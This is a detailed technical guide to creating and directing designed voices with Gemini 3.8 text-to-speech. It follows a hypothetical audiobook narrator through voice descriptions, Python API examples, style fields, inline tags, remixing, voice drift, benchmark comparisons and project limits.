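Suppose the audiobook publisher has searched the library and found no hoarse Scottish woman who sounds about seventy-five. The producer can now write a description of Margaret and have Gemini create a voice for her. The steps are:

1. Write a description of the speaker, leaving out anything that applies only to certain lines.
2. Submit it, either on the Google AI Studio website or from a program. A program sends it to the Voices endpoint as a voice of type `prompted`.
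3. Listen to the sample recording that comes back with the voice's identifier.
4. Have the new voice read a passage from the real script.
5. Keep the voice, or try again with the same description or a better one.
6. Store the identifier of the chosen voice, along with the description and the sample.

Creating a voice uses the same address as searching the library, `/v1beta/voices`. A GET request lists the voices and a POST request adds one. Google's general text-to-speech guide doesn't include a complete request for creating a voice, but according to Tech Dev Notes, Google added a separate page on voice design to its documentation on 23 September. That page is the place to find the exact field names.

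The fourth step matters because the sample may not contain the sounds or sentences that the book needs. This Python program has the new voice read one line, with the style field empty:

```python
import base64
from google import genai

margaret = "voice_..."  # the new identifier
no_style = {"type": "speech_metadata", "style": ""}
line = {
    "type": "text",
    "text": "The last train has gone.",
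    "annotations": [no_style],
}

client = genai.Client()
reply = client.interactions.create(
    model="gemini-3.8-flash-tts",
    generation_config={"speech_config": [{"voice": margaret}]},
    response_format={"type": "audio"},
    input=[{"type": "user_input", "content": [line]}],
)

audio = base64.b64decode(reply.output_audio.data)
with open("margaret_test.wav", "wb") as wav_file:
    wav_file.write(audio)
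```

A producer who loses the identifier can get it back by listing the project's designed voices, which appear with the newest first:

```python
response = client.voices.list(type_=["prompted"])

for voice in response.voices or []:
    print(voice.id, voice.display_name)
```

Google also returns the sample again when a program looks up a stored voice. In the Gemini API, a project is the account that a program's requests belong to, and each project has its own store of voices, so the producer should note which project a voice is in. Constantin reports that users can reuse custom voices "across projects", but "projects" there probably means different pieces of creative work.

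The Gemini app may eventually offer a simpler version of this process. Keverenge and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* that Google is working on a "Create a voice" feature for the app. Users would describe an accent, tone and speaking speed, or press "Surprise me" to get a new voice without writing anything. Google had not released the feature when they wrote on 24 November.

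### What a description can set

Google DeepMind says users can describe a persona, such as a "warm documentary narrator" or an "eccentric fantasy character", and adjust accent, age, pitch and texture. Texture seems to mean roughly the same as timbre. Gender isn't in that list, but Google's developer guide treats it as part of the voice, so it belongs in the description too.

| Trait | Wording that narrows the choice | Wording that leaves it wide open |
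|---|---|---|
| Role or persona | "a retired school caretaker" | "an interesting character" |
| Language and accent | "English with a Glasgow accent" | "British" |
| Apparent age | "about 75" | "mature" |
| Gender | "a woman" | "a person" |
| Pitch | "low for a woman" | "low" |
| Texture | "slightly hoarse" | "distinctive" |
| Usual manner | "unhurried and matter-of-fact" | "good to listen to" |

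These wordings are examples, not phrases Google recommends. Some solve problems that the library's filters can't. For example, "low for a woman" removes the ambiguity in the pitch filter's "low".

A role describes a voice in the fewest words, but it is also the riskiest thing to include. "Documentary narrator" suggests a pace, a level of formality, and probably an age and gender. If the model associates the role with different traits than the user does, the voice will be wrong in several ways at once. It is safer to name the role and also specify any trait that matters.

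Google's own examples show how much a short description can leave out. A "high-energy DJ from Melbourne" has a role, an accent and a manner, but no age, gender, pitch or texture. That may be fine for a radio advert that needs only a lively Australian voice. The "Japanese dragon" could be a dragon that speaks Japanese, one that speaks English with a Japanese accent, or the long, wingless kind from Japanese legend speaking any language. Constantin gives only these brief labels, so Google's full descriptions may well have been clearer. Naming the language and the accent separately makes a description less ambiguous.

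Some traits are also easier for the model than others. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS scored 60.8 for accents on Hume AI's voice-design benchmark, compared with 45.4 for ElevenLabs and 35.8 for Inworld, another speech company. On single voice qualities, Gemini was slightly behind, with 74.6 against their 76.6 and 76.3. These scores favor choosing Gemini for Margaret's accent but not for her hoarseness.

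### Keeping passing moods out

The casting brief for Margaret includes a "dry sense of humour", and the novel presumably has chapters where she is frightened, tired or furious. The description should leave out all of these moods. A simple test is whether a phrase would still be true of her the next morning. She may no longer be frightened by then, but she will still be from Glasgow and a little hoarse.

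Temporary states go in the style field, which the developer guide uses for directions such as "out of breath" and "whispered urgently". A single sigh or cough goes in the script as an inline tag. "Speaks slowly" belongs in the description if Margaret is a slow talker, and in the style field if she is choosing her words carefully in one scene.

Being strict about this also helps keep the sample calm. If the producer describes Margaret as terrified, some of the fear in the sample may carry over into a scene where she is ordering lunch.

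ElevenLabs separates voice from delivery less strictly. Its *What kind of voices can I create using Voice Design?* lists emotion and pacing among the things a description can include, along with age, gender and accent. This makes sense for a voice with only one job. The Melbourne DJ will be high-energy in every link between songs, so that energy is as much a part of the voice as the accent. It makes less sense for Margaret, whose voice has to last nine hours.

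Her sense of humour is a harder case because, although it is permanent and so passes the test, listeners will get most of it from what she says and how she times it. "Matter-of-fact" probably works better in the description than "funny", which might make her sound amused by her own jokes.

### Three drafts of Margaret

The following drafts and the problems they might cause are invented. These examples show how a producer could reason about a description before and after hearing the results.

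The producer starts with this:

> An older Scottish woman with a nice voice for an audiobook.

"Older" could mean fifty-five or ninety. "Scottish" covers the accents of Glasgow, Edinburgh, Aberdeen and the Highlands, which sound very different to locals. "Nice" rules out almost no voices, and the draft doesn't mention pitch or texture. The phrase "for an audiobook" might also push the model towards a trained narrator's polished voice, but the brief calls for an ordinary woman telling her own story.

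A draft like this is still worth trying once or twice, because it takes little effort and might produce a voice the producer likes but wouldn't have thought to describe. Listening to the samples also helps the producer decide which missing details matter. The age can stay vague if a sample sounds sixty and the producer doesn't mind, but if it sounds like Edinburgh and the producer dislikes that, the next draft needs to name a city.

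Then the producer shows the draft to colleagues. The author wants Margaret to have plenty of life in her, the sales team worries about listeners abroad, and the editor has just read a very sad chapter:

> The speaker is a woman in her late seventies with a youthful, energetic voice. Her Glasgow accent is broad, but neutral enough for listeners anywhere. She sounds smooth, clear and a little hoarse. Her tone is sad but funny.

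This description is more detailed than the first draft but probably worse. An accent can't be both broad and neutral, so the model has to drop one or produce something in between, perhaps a mild accent from nowhere in particular. "Smooth" and "hoarse" also conflict. "Sad but funny" describes moods, which don't belong in the description at all.

"Late seventies" and "youthful" conflict less clearly, since many people in their seventies have strong, lively voices. But listeners usually guess a younger age when a voice sounds youthful, and descriptions in the training data may well reflect such guesses. The producer should listen for which instruction had less effect on the voice. If the voice sounds fifty, "youthful" probably had more influence than "late seventies".

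It's better to resolve the contradictions by asking what each colleague wanted than by choosing one word from each pair at random. The author wanted "youthful" only to keep Margaret from sounding like a feeble old lady, so "strong and steady" can replace it. The sales team wanted people to understand her, which depends more on articulation than on accent. Whoever added "smooth" may just have been worried about listeners hearing a raspy voice for nine hours.

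> A woman of about 75 from Glasgow, speaking English with a natural Glasgow accent and clear articulation. Her voice is strong and steady, low for a woman, and slightly hoarse. She talks at an unhurried pace and sounds calm and matter-of-fact, like someone telling a story to a neighbour. Clean recording with no background noise.

Every phrase now has a purpose, and none contradicts another. The mention of the neighbour is meant to discourage a theatrical delivery. The last sentence describes the recording rather than the speaker. ElevenLabs lists audio quality among the things its users can describe. Google doesn't, but the sentence is unlikely to do any harm.

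Many women's voices would still fit the description. It doesn't specify how nasal or breathy Margaret sounds, or exactly how hoarse "slightly" is. Adding ten more adjectives wouldn't settle these details, so the producer now has to choose by ear.

Accent is the first thing to check, ideally with help from someone who knows Glasgow. "The girl spilled a bottle of water" is a useful test line because Scottish speakers usually pronounce the *r* in "girl", and many Glaswegians replace the *t*s in "bottle" and "water" with a catch in the throat. A voice that pronounces the *r* but otherwise sounds like a newsreader may have a general Scottish accent. Age is the next thing to check, preferably with a listener who hasn't read the description. Hoarseness needs a longer passage, since a rasp that adds character to one sentence can become tiring by the end of a page.

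### Rewriting or just trying again

The model chooses details that the description leaves out partly by chance, so one disappointing sample is weak evidence that the description is at fault. The producer could change "about 75" to "about 80", get an older-sounding voice and conclude that the new wording worked, when the old wording might have produced a similar voice on a second try.

Creating several voices from one draft of the description before editing it helps the producer tell a problem with the wording from chance variation. If half the voices from a description sounded too young by chance, five in a row would do so only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). So if all five sound too young, the producer should suspect the wording or a limit of the model, but if only one does, the wording is probably fine.

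Similar arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many attempts to plan for. If each attempt has probability *p* of producing an acceptable voice, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 30%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 66% with three attempts, 83% with five and 97% with ten. The 30% is only an example, and *p* could be much lower for a rare combination of traits. If ten attempts at a clear description all fail in the same way, an eleventh probably isn't worth making.

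Rejected voices made through the API probably also count towards Google's limit of 200 custom voices per project, because Google gives each designed voice a persistent identifier when it is created. If so, a cast of 40 characters would fill a project at five attempts each. Developers can avoid this limit for copied voices by storing the voice keys themselves, as Google's *Voice replication* describes, but the general guide offers no equivalent for designed voices.

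### Controls that other companies offer

ElevenLabs makes finding a good voice easier by returning three at a time. It charges once for all three, based on the length of the preview text, and only the voice the user saves takes up a slot. The user can also choose the preview text, so a producer could paste in a paragraph of Margaret's narration and hear three candidate voices read it. This combines the third and fourth steps of the Gemini procedure.

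Gradium, another speech company, describes a similar system in its guide *Voice Design*. Users write the description in five short parts, listen to a few candidates and turn the one they like into a permanent voice. Qwen works more like Gemini and returns one voice with a preview.

| Company | Voices per request | Other controls | How a user keeps a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Three | Preview text, loudness, guidance scale | Saves one of the three |
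| Gradium | "A few" | Description in five parts | Converts one to a permanent voice |
| Qwen | One | Choice of the model that will speak | Uses the name that comes back |
| Gemini | One | Remixing | Uses the identifier that comes back |

The guidance scale is the most interesting of these controls. ElevenLabs explains only that it determines how closely the voice follows the description. The name suggests a common technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes two predictions, one with the description and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. If *d* is the description, *s* the script, *x* the next piece of speech and *w* the guidance scale, the usual formula is:

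score(*x*) = log P(*x* | *s*) + *w* × [log P(*x* | *d*, *s*) − log P(*x* | *s*)]

At *w* = 0 the description has no effect, and at *w* = 1 the model follows it as usual. If asking for a hoarse voice makes a certain rough sound twice as probable, then at *w* = 3 the software multiplies that sound's original probability by 2³, or eight, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. If ElevenLabs does something like this, a high setting should help when the model ignores part of a description, but it could also turn "slightly hoarse" into very hoarse.

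Google's general guide doesn't mention a guidance scale, a choice of preview text or multiple candidates for Gemini, though its separate voice-design page may have more options. Users can get three candidates by sending the same description three times, and the program above will read any text with each of them. The closest substitute for a guidance scale is to change the wording, for example from "slightly hoarse" to "hoarse", and see whether the voices change.

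### Remixing a voice that is nearly right

A generated voice may have the right accent and warmth but be too high. Adding "very low" to the description and sending it again would create a different voice, which might lack the qualities the producer liked in the first. Remixing avoids this by starting from the existing voice.

Google announced remixing as "coming soon" on 23 September, when Constantin reported that it would adjust timbre, pitch, pace and accent. By 27 October, the developer guide included a note that using a saved voice as the base for a remix keeps the original from expiring. Remixing became available on 4 November.

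Age isn't one of the four adjustments that Constantin lists. To make a voice sound older, the producer might have to ask for changes that listeners associate with age, such as a rougher timbre and a slower pace. This could work well for a voice that sounds ten years too young, but a new description would probably work better for one that sounds like a teenager.

A remix may also change more than the user intends. Timbre, pitch and accent all help make a voice recognizable, so a large change to any of them could make Margaret sound like a different person. The remix is a new voice, so the producer can keep both identifiers and compare the two on the same passage before choosing. Making small changes one at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a problem.

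### Refusals and other failures

Google's text-to-speech guide doesn't list the descriptions that voice design will refuse. Descriptions that name real people are probably among them, since they come close to copying a voice without consent. Developers who let the public write descriptions should still plan for refusals. Their programs should check that voice design has returned an identifier before requesting speech, and should report a failure to the user instead of quietly substituting Kore.

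Other likely causes of failure are a full project and the wrong choice of model, since Flash-Lite may not be able to create voices. A developer whose request fails on Flash-Lite should try it on Flash TTS before rewriting the description.

If the model doesn't recognise "Glaswegian" or can't reconcile two instructions, it may still return a pleasant voice, which makes the failure harder to spot than an error would be. The guide doesn't mention any warning when part of a description has no effect, so the only check is to listen to the voice and compare it with the description phrase by phrase.

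Descriptions are also a poor place for sounds that don't come from the speaker. The guide advises developers to avoid tags for effects such as applause and thuds, and the same probably applies to descriptions. The Melbourne DJ's backing track and the dragon's wingbeats are better added in sound editing.

The same goes for a scene where Margaret leaves a voicemail. ElevenLabs suggests phrases like "Sounds like a voicemail" for users who want low-quality audio, but a voice designed that way would be useless for the rest of the book. With Gemini, the producer can keep the clean voice and request that one passage in mu-law, an audio format that telephone networks use, at 8,000 samples per second instead of 24,000. Margaret will sound as though she is on the phone.

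## Directing how the voice delivers a line

Now that Margaret's voice is ready, the producer has to direct its performance. Gemini 3.8 reads the script aloud word for word, so every direction has to go in the style field or an inline tag. The style field applies to a whole turn, which is a stretch of script with its own settings, such as a line of dialogue or a paragraph of narration.

The models apply this rule quite literally. When Scenario tested misplaced directions, the voice read "(whispering nervously)" and "speak slowly and calmly" aloud as dialogue when they appeared in the script. It skipped directions in square brackets, such as `[scared]`, and read the line as though they weren't there.

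A skipped stage direction is more troublesome than one read aloud because it is harder to notice. The recording still has all the right words, so the producer may decide that the model is bad at sounding scared when it never received the instruction.

### Reusing a prompt from version 3.1

Both mistakes were good practice in the spring, when Google Cloud recommended a formula for version 3.1 that alternated spoken text with tags in square brackets for pacing, expression and pauses. The tool Willison built for that model in April had a single box labelled "Script / Prompt". His September tool for 3.8 has a separate "Delivery style" box for every line. Google Cloud already had separate fields for the prompt and the text with the older 2.5 models, although one of its examples still put `[extremely fast]` in the text.

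Version 3.1 also sometimes read its directions aloud. In May, Google listed this as a fault and suggested opening the prompt with an instruction to synthesize speech and labelling where the transcript begins. Version 3.8 is likely to read that instruction and label aloud as well.

If the model reads its directions aloud, the longest prompts will add the most unwanted speech. Google's example prompt for Gemini 3.1 introduced Jaz, a radio DJ from Brixton in London, with a profile, a scene, director's notes and some context. It used about 190 words of direction for a script of about 50. At 150 words a minute, the listener would hear about a minute and a quarter of directions before the script began, including descriptions of the studio and the position of Jaz's soft palate.

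A developer can take such a prompt apart piece by piece:

| In the 3.1 prompt | In 3.8 |
|---|---|
| A radio DJ with a Brixton accent | Description of a designed voice |
| The name "Jaz R." | Leave out |
| A glass-walled studio at 10 PM | Leave out |
| A grin that listeners can hear | Voice description, or "bright and smiling" in the style field |
| High-speed delivery | Voice description if Jaz always talks fast, otherwise "speaking rapidly" in the style field |
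| `Say cheerfully:` before the line | "cheerful" in the style field |
| `[excitedly]` | "excited" in the style field |
| `[laughs]` | `<laugh>` at the same place in the script |
| `Joe:` before a line of dialogue | The turn's speaker setting |

Google now recommends shorter directions, too. In May it told developers to describe the style in as much detail as necessary, and preferred two sentences about "infectious enthusiasm" to the phrase "energetic and enthusiastic". It did warn that too many strict rules could make the performance worse. For 3.8, Google suggests starting with an empty style field, then adding something as short as "casual, friendly", partly because long instructions tend to make the voice drift.

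Changing the model's name in an old program is therefore not enough. A developer who changes only the name in one of the "Say cheerfully:" samples from Google's guide should expect to hear those two words at the start of the recording. Delaying the rewrite is also risky, since Scenario warned its customers in October that 3.1 might stop working as early as 17 November.

### The style field

A style applies to a whole turn. It can set emotion, pace, volume, pitch or manner, and Google's examples include "sarcastic", "monotone and flat" and "speaking slowly". Willison gave one of his pelicans the style "calm and unimpressed". All of these describe something a listener could hear. Backstory such as "Margaret has never forgiven her sister" may help a human actor, but it doesn't specify whether she should sound cold, hurt or falsely cheerful.

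Age, gender and permanent accent don't belong here because the voice already determines them. If the producer gives Margaret's voice the style "young man from Texas", the model has a reference for one speaker and a written request for another. It might ignore the request or produce something in between, and neither would give the producer Danny's voice. Google described a similar clash in 3.1 between a deep male voice and a request to speak like a young girl.

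A style direction can include a temporary accent. Keverenge lists dialect changes among the line-by-line directions that the models can follow, and Google's warning covers only permanent changes. If Margaret mimics her English doctor for one sentence, "imitating a posh English accent" is a reasonable style for that turn because she is only doing an impression.

Some services leave out the style field. Scenario is one of them, so its users have to get a sustained mood from the choice of voice and the writing.

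### Tags for momentary sounds

Google recommends about 35 inline tags. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind of sound | Tags |
|---|---|
| Breathing | `<breath>`, `<heavy breath>`, `<exhales>`, `<gasp>`, `<pant>`, `<sigh>` |
| Laughter | `<cackle>`, `<chuckle>`, `<giggle>`, `<laugh>`, `<snicker>` |
| Distress | `<cry>`, `<groan>`, `<moan>`, `<sob>`, `<whimper>` |
| Coughs and the like | `<cough>`, `<sneeze>`, `<snort>`, `<throat-clearing>`, `<yawn>` |
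| Anger, effort, impatience or relief | `<argh>`, `<growl>`, `<grr>`, `<grunt>`, `<hiss>`, `<pff>`, `<phew>`, `<tsk>` |
| Loud or quiet voice | `<cheer>`, `<scream>`, `<shout>`, `<shriek>`, `<whispers>` |
| Silence | `<short pause>`, `<long pause>` |

Version 3.1 had no fixed list of tags, and Google encouraged people to invent their own, such as `[like a cartoon dog]`. In 3.8, according to the developer guide, style and pace belong in the style field. The guide is a safer authority than the product page, where Google DeepMind advertises tags that command "style, pace, and delivery", which could give the impression that invented tags still work.

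Google doesn't say its list of tags is complete, but using only the listed tags is safer. When Scenario's testers tried `<sniff>`, which isn't on the list, the voice began reading the later tags aloud. A listed tag can fail too. In one trailer script, the voice said "short pause" on two takes in a row, although the same tag worked everywhere else. Replacing it with `<long pause>` solved the problem.

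Scenario advises placing tags between sentences, where they worked cleanly in all its examples. Google also puts them in the middle of a sentence, as in "Excuse me `<cough>` as I was saying". A cough that interrupts a sentence has to go in the middle, but it is probably better to try a sigh or a laugh between sentences first. Tag names stay in English even when the text is in another language.

Google lists whispering both as a tag, `<whispers>`, and as a style, but doesn't explain how many words the tag affects. The style field is better for a turn that Margaret whispers throughout.

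### Pauses, stress and interjections

Commas, dashes and ellipses give the lightest control over timing, producing the small hesitations of ordinary talk. Pause tags produce longer gaps. In one of Scenario's recordings, two `<long pause>` tags produced silences of about 2.1 and 2.5 seconds, compared with roughly half a second between ordinary sentences. In an audiobook, a pause that long suits the moment before a revelation but would be irritating after every paragraph.

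Hesitation can also come from the words. Google suggests writing scripts the way people talk, with an "uh" or a "hm" where a speaker would search for a word. This is good advice for a podcast or a phone agent, but the audiobook publisher can't follow it, because the voice will speak any "uh" the producer adds, and that would change the author's text.

Capital letters put stress on a word. "I told HIM" and "I TOLD him" are different complaints, and the capitals indicate which one Margaret is making. Short words such as "US" and "IT" might be read as initials when capitalized, though this is a guess that is easy to check by listening.

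Spelling can fix pronunciation as well. When Scenario used an invented name, Brannock, transcription software transcribed it as "Brennok". Scenario recommends writing difficult names the way they sound. Margaret might well mention Milngavie, a town near Glasgow that locals pronounce "mull-guy". If the voice mispronounces it, the producer can write "Mull-guy" in the script and keep a separate copy with the proper spelling.

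In dialogue, pipe characters mark words that the listener says while someone else is talking. In `The last train has gone |oh no| so you may as well stay.`, one character speaks the sentence and the other says "oh no" partway through. Google also gives an example of two people talking over each other for an entire sentence, with their words alternating, and says that such overlaps work best on Flash TTS.

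But pipes only work with two speakers in the same request, so they can't be used with Margaret's designed voice. The producer has to generate Danny's "oh no" separately and lay it over her line in a sound editor.

### Adjustable parameters without numbers

Speech software has traditionally used numerical settings for delivery. Many systems accept SSML, a markup language that lets developers request speech at 80% of normal speed or two semitones higher. Because Gemini offers control over pitch and pace, readers may expect similar settings.

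Users direct Gemini's delivery almost entirely in words. Google's guide gives no numerical setting for pitch or pace, only phrases such as "high pitch" and "speaking rapidly". Scenario reports that its versions of the models have no speed or pitch controls and don't recognise standard SSML. The voice library's pitch filter only sorts existing voices. Remixing can change pitch and pace, but it creates a new voice, which is excessive when only one line needs to be slower.

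The few numeric settings control other things. The sample rate affects the file's sound quality. Google Cloud's guide to the 2.5 models describes a temperature setting, available through Vertex AI, that ranges from just above 0 to 2. Higher temperatures make the output more random, so repeated takes differ more. Temperature doesn't make a voice faster or higher-pitched, and Google's guide to the 3.8 models doesn't mention it.

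Words are a natural way to ask for "weary" or "sarcastic", which no slider could express, but a poor way to ask for exact amounts. A developer could write "20% slower" in the style field, but nothing in Google's guide suggests that the model would slow the speech by exactly that much, so "slightly slower" gives a more realistic idea of what to expect. When the timing has to be exact, it is easier to edit the recording afterwards. If an advert runs to 33 seconds and the slot is 30, an audio editor can speed it up by 10% without changing the pitch. The editor can also cut a two-second pause to one second.

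### One passage, three ways

In this invented passage from the novel, Margaret is stranded at a station:

> The last train had gone. I sat down on the bench and unwrapped my sandwich, because there was no sense in wasting it. Then the lights went out, one after another, all the way along the platform. Somebody was walking towards me. I couldn't see a face. It was Danny, the daft boy, and he had brought my umbrella.

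The first version uses the passage unchanged, with an empty style field and no tags. Google recommends starting this way, and the passage may need nothing more. The wording already makes it clear that the sandwich is funny and the footsteps are not, and the short sentences slow the reading down at the right place. If the result is too flat, the producer still learns which parts need direction.

The second version keeps the script and adds one style:

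> Style: hushed and unhurried

A single style has to suit all 59 words. "Frightened" would fit the middle of the passage, but Margaret would also sound frightened in the part about her sandwich and after she recognises Danny. "Hushed and unhurried" suits a woman telling the story years later to somebody across a kitchen table, but the fear and the relief will probably both be mild.

The third version lets her live through it again:

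| Turn | Style field | Script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | The last train had gone. I sat down on the bench and unwrapped my sandwich, because there was no sense in wasting it. |
| 2 | frightened, very quiet | Then the lights went out, one after another, all the way along the platform. `<short pause>` Somebody was walking towards me. I couldn't see a face. |
| 3 | relieved and fond | `<exhales>` It was DANNY, the daft boy, and he had brought my umbrella. |

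The first turn has no style because Margaret's usual matter-of-fact manner suits it, and a calm opening contrasts with the fear that follows. In the second, a short pause lets her hear the footsteps before she mentions them. The pause goes between two sentences, as Scenario advises, and is short because a two-second silence would be melodramatic. The third turn starts with a breath out, so that she sounds relieved before she explains why. The capitals make "Danny" sound like a discovery. There is no `<laugh>` because "the daft boy" is already affectionate and a laugh as well might be too much.

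Google's single-voice examples contain one turn each, so the straightforward method is to send three requests with the same voice identifier and join the recordings. By default, each recording arrives as a WAV file with its own header, a short block of data describing the format. A program that joins them should request raw audio or remove the headers first. The joins should fall where a reader would take a breath. The model generates the second turn without access to the first recording, so a cut in the middle of a sentence could leave a jump in pitch or pace.

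Google isn't wholly consistent about when to start a new turn. It tells developers to do so when the emotion changes, but it also gives "muttering, then reassuring" as an example of a style. Perhaps that example is meant for a small change within a short line.

The evidence on whether a model can manage a large emotional change by itself is mixed. *InstructTTSEval* (2025), the benchmark on which the Qwen team tested its voices, found that older speech models handled extreme emotional transitions badly and struggled with natural vocal sounds. Scenario later had Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS read a wedding toast that goes from nervous laughter to tears and back in a single take, using only the writing and the tags. It reports that the crying also affected the delivery of the surrounding words. This is only one recording, on the website of a company that sells access to the model, but it suggests that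 producers no longer have to split a passage to change its emotion, though splitting still lets them choose where the change happens. A producer could try the station scene in one take, with the tags and no styles, before splitting it into three.

### How well the models follow a direction

Google DeepMind publishes a score for "Style Tag Control" with a single tag, alongside results from Hume AI's tests:

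| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 4.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 4.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 4.31 |
| Inworld TTS-2 | 4.15 |
| ElevenLabs v3 conversational | 3.97 |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 3.89 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 3.37 |

The gain from 3.1 to 3.8 is 0.03, which could easily be chance. Google DeepMind doesn't give the scale, the number of ratings or a margin of error. If listeners rated the recordings from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the number of independent ratings needed for each model before a gap of 0.03 would count as statistically significant is:

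2 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 8,500

Hume AI may have that many ratings. Its Hugging Face post *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports 785,000 ratings of text-to-speech, but these cover many systems and measures. Even a real difference of 0.03 would be too small to notice in an audiobook.

So the new style field makes directions tidier without making the model noticeably better at following them. Version 3.1 was already ahead of rival systems on this measure, and the new release improved much more on others. The score for dialogue between speakers rose from 3.60 to 4.14, and a combined score for reliability and expressiveness rose from 0.783 to 0.920.

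The gap between the two new models is just as small, so there is little reason to pay for Flash TTS when a line needs only one simple direction. But the score covers one tag at a time, and a script full of sobs and gasps is harder to deliver. Scenario found that tags "land a little lighter" on Flash-Lite, and Google recommends Flash TTS for scripts that use them heavily.

When an old project moves to 3.8, directions that worked before should still work once they are in the right place, but those that never worked probably still won't. If 3.1 couldn't produce a convincing sarcastic reading of a line, trying another voice or splitting the turn will likely help more than looking for a stronger word for "sarcastic".

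## Keeping a voice consistent across a long production

Margaret's story lasts nine hours, and a single request can't produce that much audio. The publisher will have to generate her voice hundreds of times over days or weeks, and every recording has to sound like the same woman. The main danger is voice drift, an unwanted change in how a voice sounds within or between recordings.

*Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes voice drift in the previous model. With the same voice and settings, one output could sound exactly right and the next like a different speaker, perhaps older or younger. A later output might then sound close to the original again. The developer who wrote the post called this the main obstacle to using the model in a product. The requests went through a gateway rather than straight to Google, so the model may not have been the only cause.

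### Hearing drift

A jump between two recordings is easy to hear when they play one after the other. A gradual change within a recording is harder to notice because the listener gets used to it, but the producer can check for it by playing the first and last ten seconds back to back. Both clips should be in the same mood, since Margaret is supposed to sound different when she is frightened. Besides her pitch, accent and hoarseness, the producer should listen for changes in room tone, the faint background sound of a recording. A change in room tone can make a join obvious even when the voice matches.

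Across nine hours of audio, software can help the producer decide where to listen. A program can compute a speaker embedding for each recording, compare it with Margaret's original sample and list the worst matches. Emotional scenes will cause some false alarms, because embeddings also change with mood. The producer can also use diarization software, which works out who is speaking when. Scenario ran diarization on its two-voice Gemini dialogues and found exactly two speakers in each. If the software finds two speakers in a chapter that Margaret reads alone, somebody should listen to that chapter again.

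Asking a general-purpose AI model to listen instead is less promising. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with human raters and found especially poor agreement on whether a voice still belonged to the same speaker.

### Why shorter instructions help

To prevent drift, Google advises reusing a voice's identifier and keeping the style field short or empty. If several turns need the same style, the wording should be identical each time. "Casual, friendly" in one chapter and "relaxed and warm" in the next are different instructions, even if the producer means the same thing by them. Google says the most common cause of drift is the long character profiles that people carry over from older models.

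The guide also advises against telling the model to keep the voice steady, with instructions such as "do not switch speaker identity" or "maintain identical timbre". It says this extra text makes drift worse, but Google publishes no measurements or explanation. One plausible reason is that the model treats everything in the style field as a description of how the turn should sound, and "maintain identical timbre" doesn't describe a sound. The reference audio behind the identifier already supplies the timbre, so the instruction adds nothing useful and may change the voice.

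Two takes of a line will differ a little even when the style field is empty. Google advises developers to accept this natural variation, and a narrator with no variation would be dull.

Dramatic scenes need the most checking. Ayllon and colleagues found that voices were most likely to lose their identity when whispering, projecting loudly, shifting pitch or moving between vocal states. Some systems kept a steady voice but produced only weak laughs and screams when testers requested them. A producer who rejects every take with a slight change in Margaret's voice may therefore end up with the flattest performances.

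### How long a voice stays stable

Constantin reported at launch that the new models support hours of audio, and Google's guide recommends Flash TTS for long narration that needs "rock-solid voice and room-tone stability". Google DeepMind cites "major improvements in long-form stability" over version 3.1 on Hume AI's tests, but its published results don't include a separate score for long recordings.

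The closest measure of voice consistency is a score for "human-like variation", which falls when delivery varies less or more from turn to turn than a person's would. Flash TTS scores 4.58, up from 3.95 for version 3.1 but below the 5.00 for ElevenLabs v3. Because the score measures delivery, a voice could score well even if it gradually came to sound like a different person.

Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI tested long recordings, though their paper covers version 3.1, not 3.8. They compared 31 system configurations. The long-form part used 80 prompts and almost 135,000 human ratings, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters judged whether the speech stayed natural, whether the speaker stayed the same, and whether the sound got worse after the opening.

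Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS ranked first for acting and expressiveness but missed the top five for long-form stability. Kokoro-82M led the stability ranking with 3.54, and Cartesia Sonic 3.5 followed with 3.53, a difference too small to matter. A model that performs short lines well can still be a worse choice for long ones.

The test is a limited guide to Margaret's nine hours because it mostly used each company's default voice rather than a designed one, and its longest texts were documents, not books. Hume AI also has an interest in the results. It sells speech models, and its founder, Alan Cowen, wrote Google's launch announcement with Leland Rechis.

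There is some evidence that the old model was weaker at keeping a voice consistent, and Google says the new one is better. No independent test of Gemini 3.8 over several hours seems to exist yet. The publisher can run a small test by having Margaret read for as long as one request allows and comparing the beginning with the end. The reading costs about 58 cents with Flash TTS.

### The limits that shape a project

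| Limit | Value | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored custom voices | 200 per project | Designed and replicated voices share the total |
| Storage time | One year from last use | Google deletes a voice that nobody uses for a year |
| Script per request | 8K tokens | Roughly 6,000 English words, or 40 minutes of speech |
| Audio per request | 64K tokens | About 43 minutes |
| Speakers per request | Two | Both must have ready-made voices |

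The word count assumes about four tokens for every three English words and a reading speed of 150 words a minute. At those rates, the script and the audio reach their limits at almost the same time. In languages that need more tokens per word, the script may reach its limit first.

The storage rule has changed since launch. Under Google's guide of 29 September, each stored voice was kept for a fixed one-year period. By 27 October, the year restarted whenever someone generated speech with the voice or used it as the base for a remix. The listed triggers don't include looking up a voice or playing its stored sample, so the publisher shouldn't rely on either to extend storage.

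The limit on speakers affects dialogue most. Designed characters need a separate request for each turn, so the model generates Danny's answer without Margaret's question, and he may sound as if he is answering somebody else. The producer has to make the exchange convincing by choosing suitable takes, adjusting the gaps and occasionally adding a style.

### An audiobook with eight voices

Suppose the novel has 81,000 words, which take nine hours to read at 150 words a minute. Margaret narrates, and Danny and six other characters have their own designed voices, so the finished cast uses eight of the project's 200 places. Saving five attempts at each character would still use only 40.

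The book has 30 chapters of about 18 minutes each. If Margaret were the only speaker, each chapter would fit in one request. But suppose the other characters have 40 lines per chapter, with narration before and after each one. Each chapter then has 40 pieces of dialogue and 41 of narration, which makes 2,430 requests for the whole book. In some sentences, such as "'The last train has gone,' said Danny, 'so you may as well stay,'" Margaret reads only the two words "said Danny," which will probably sound clipped if the model generates them alone.

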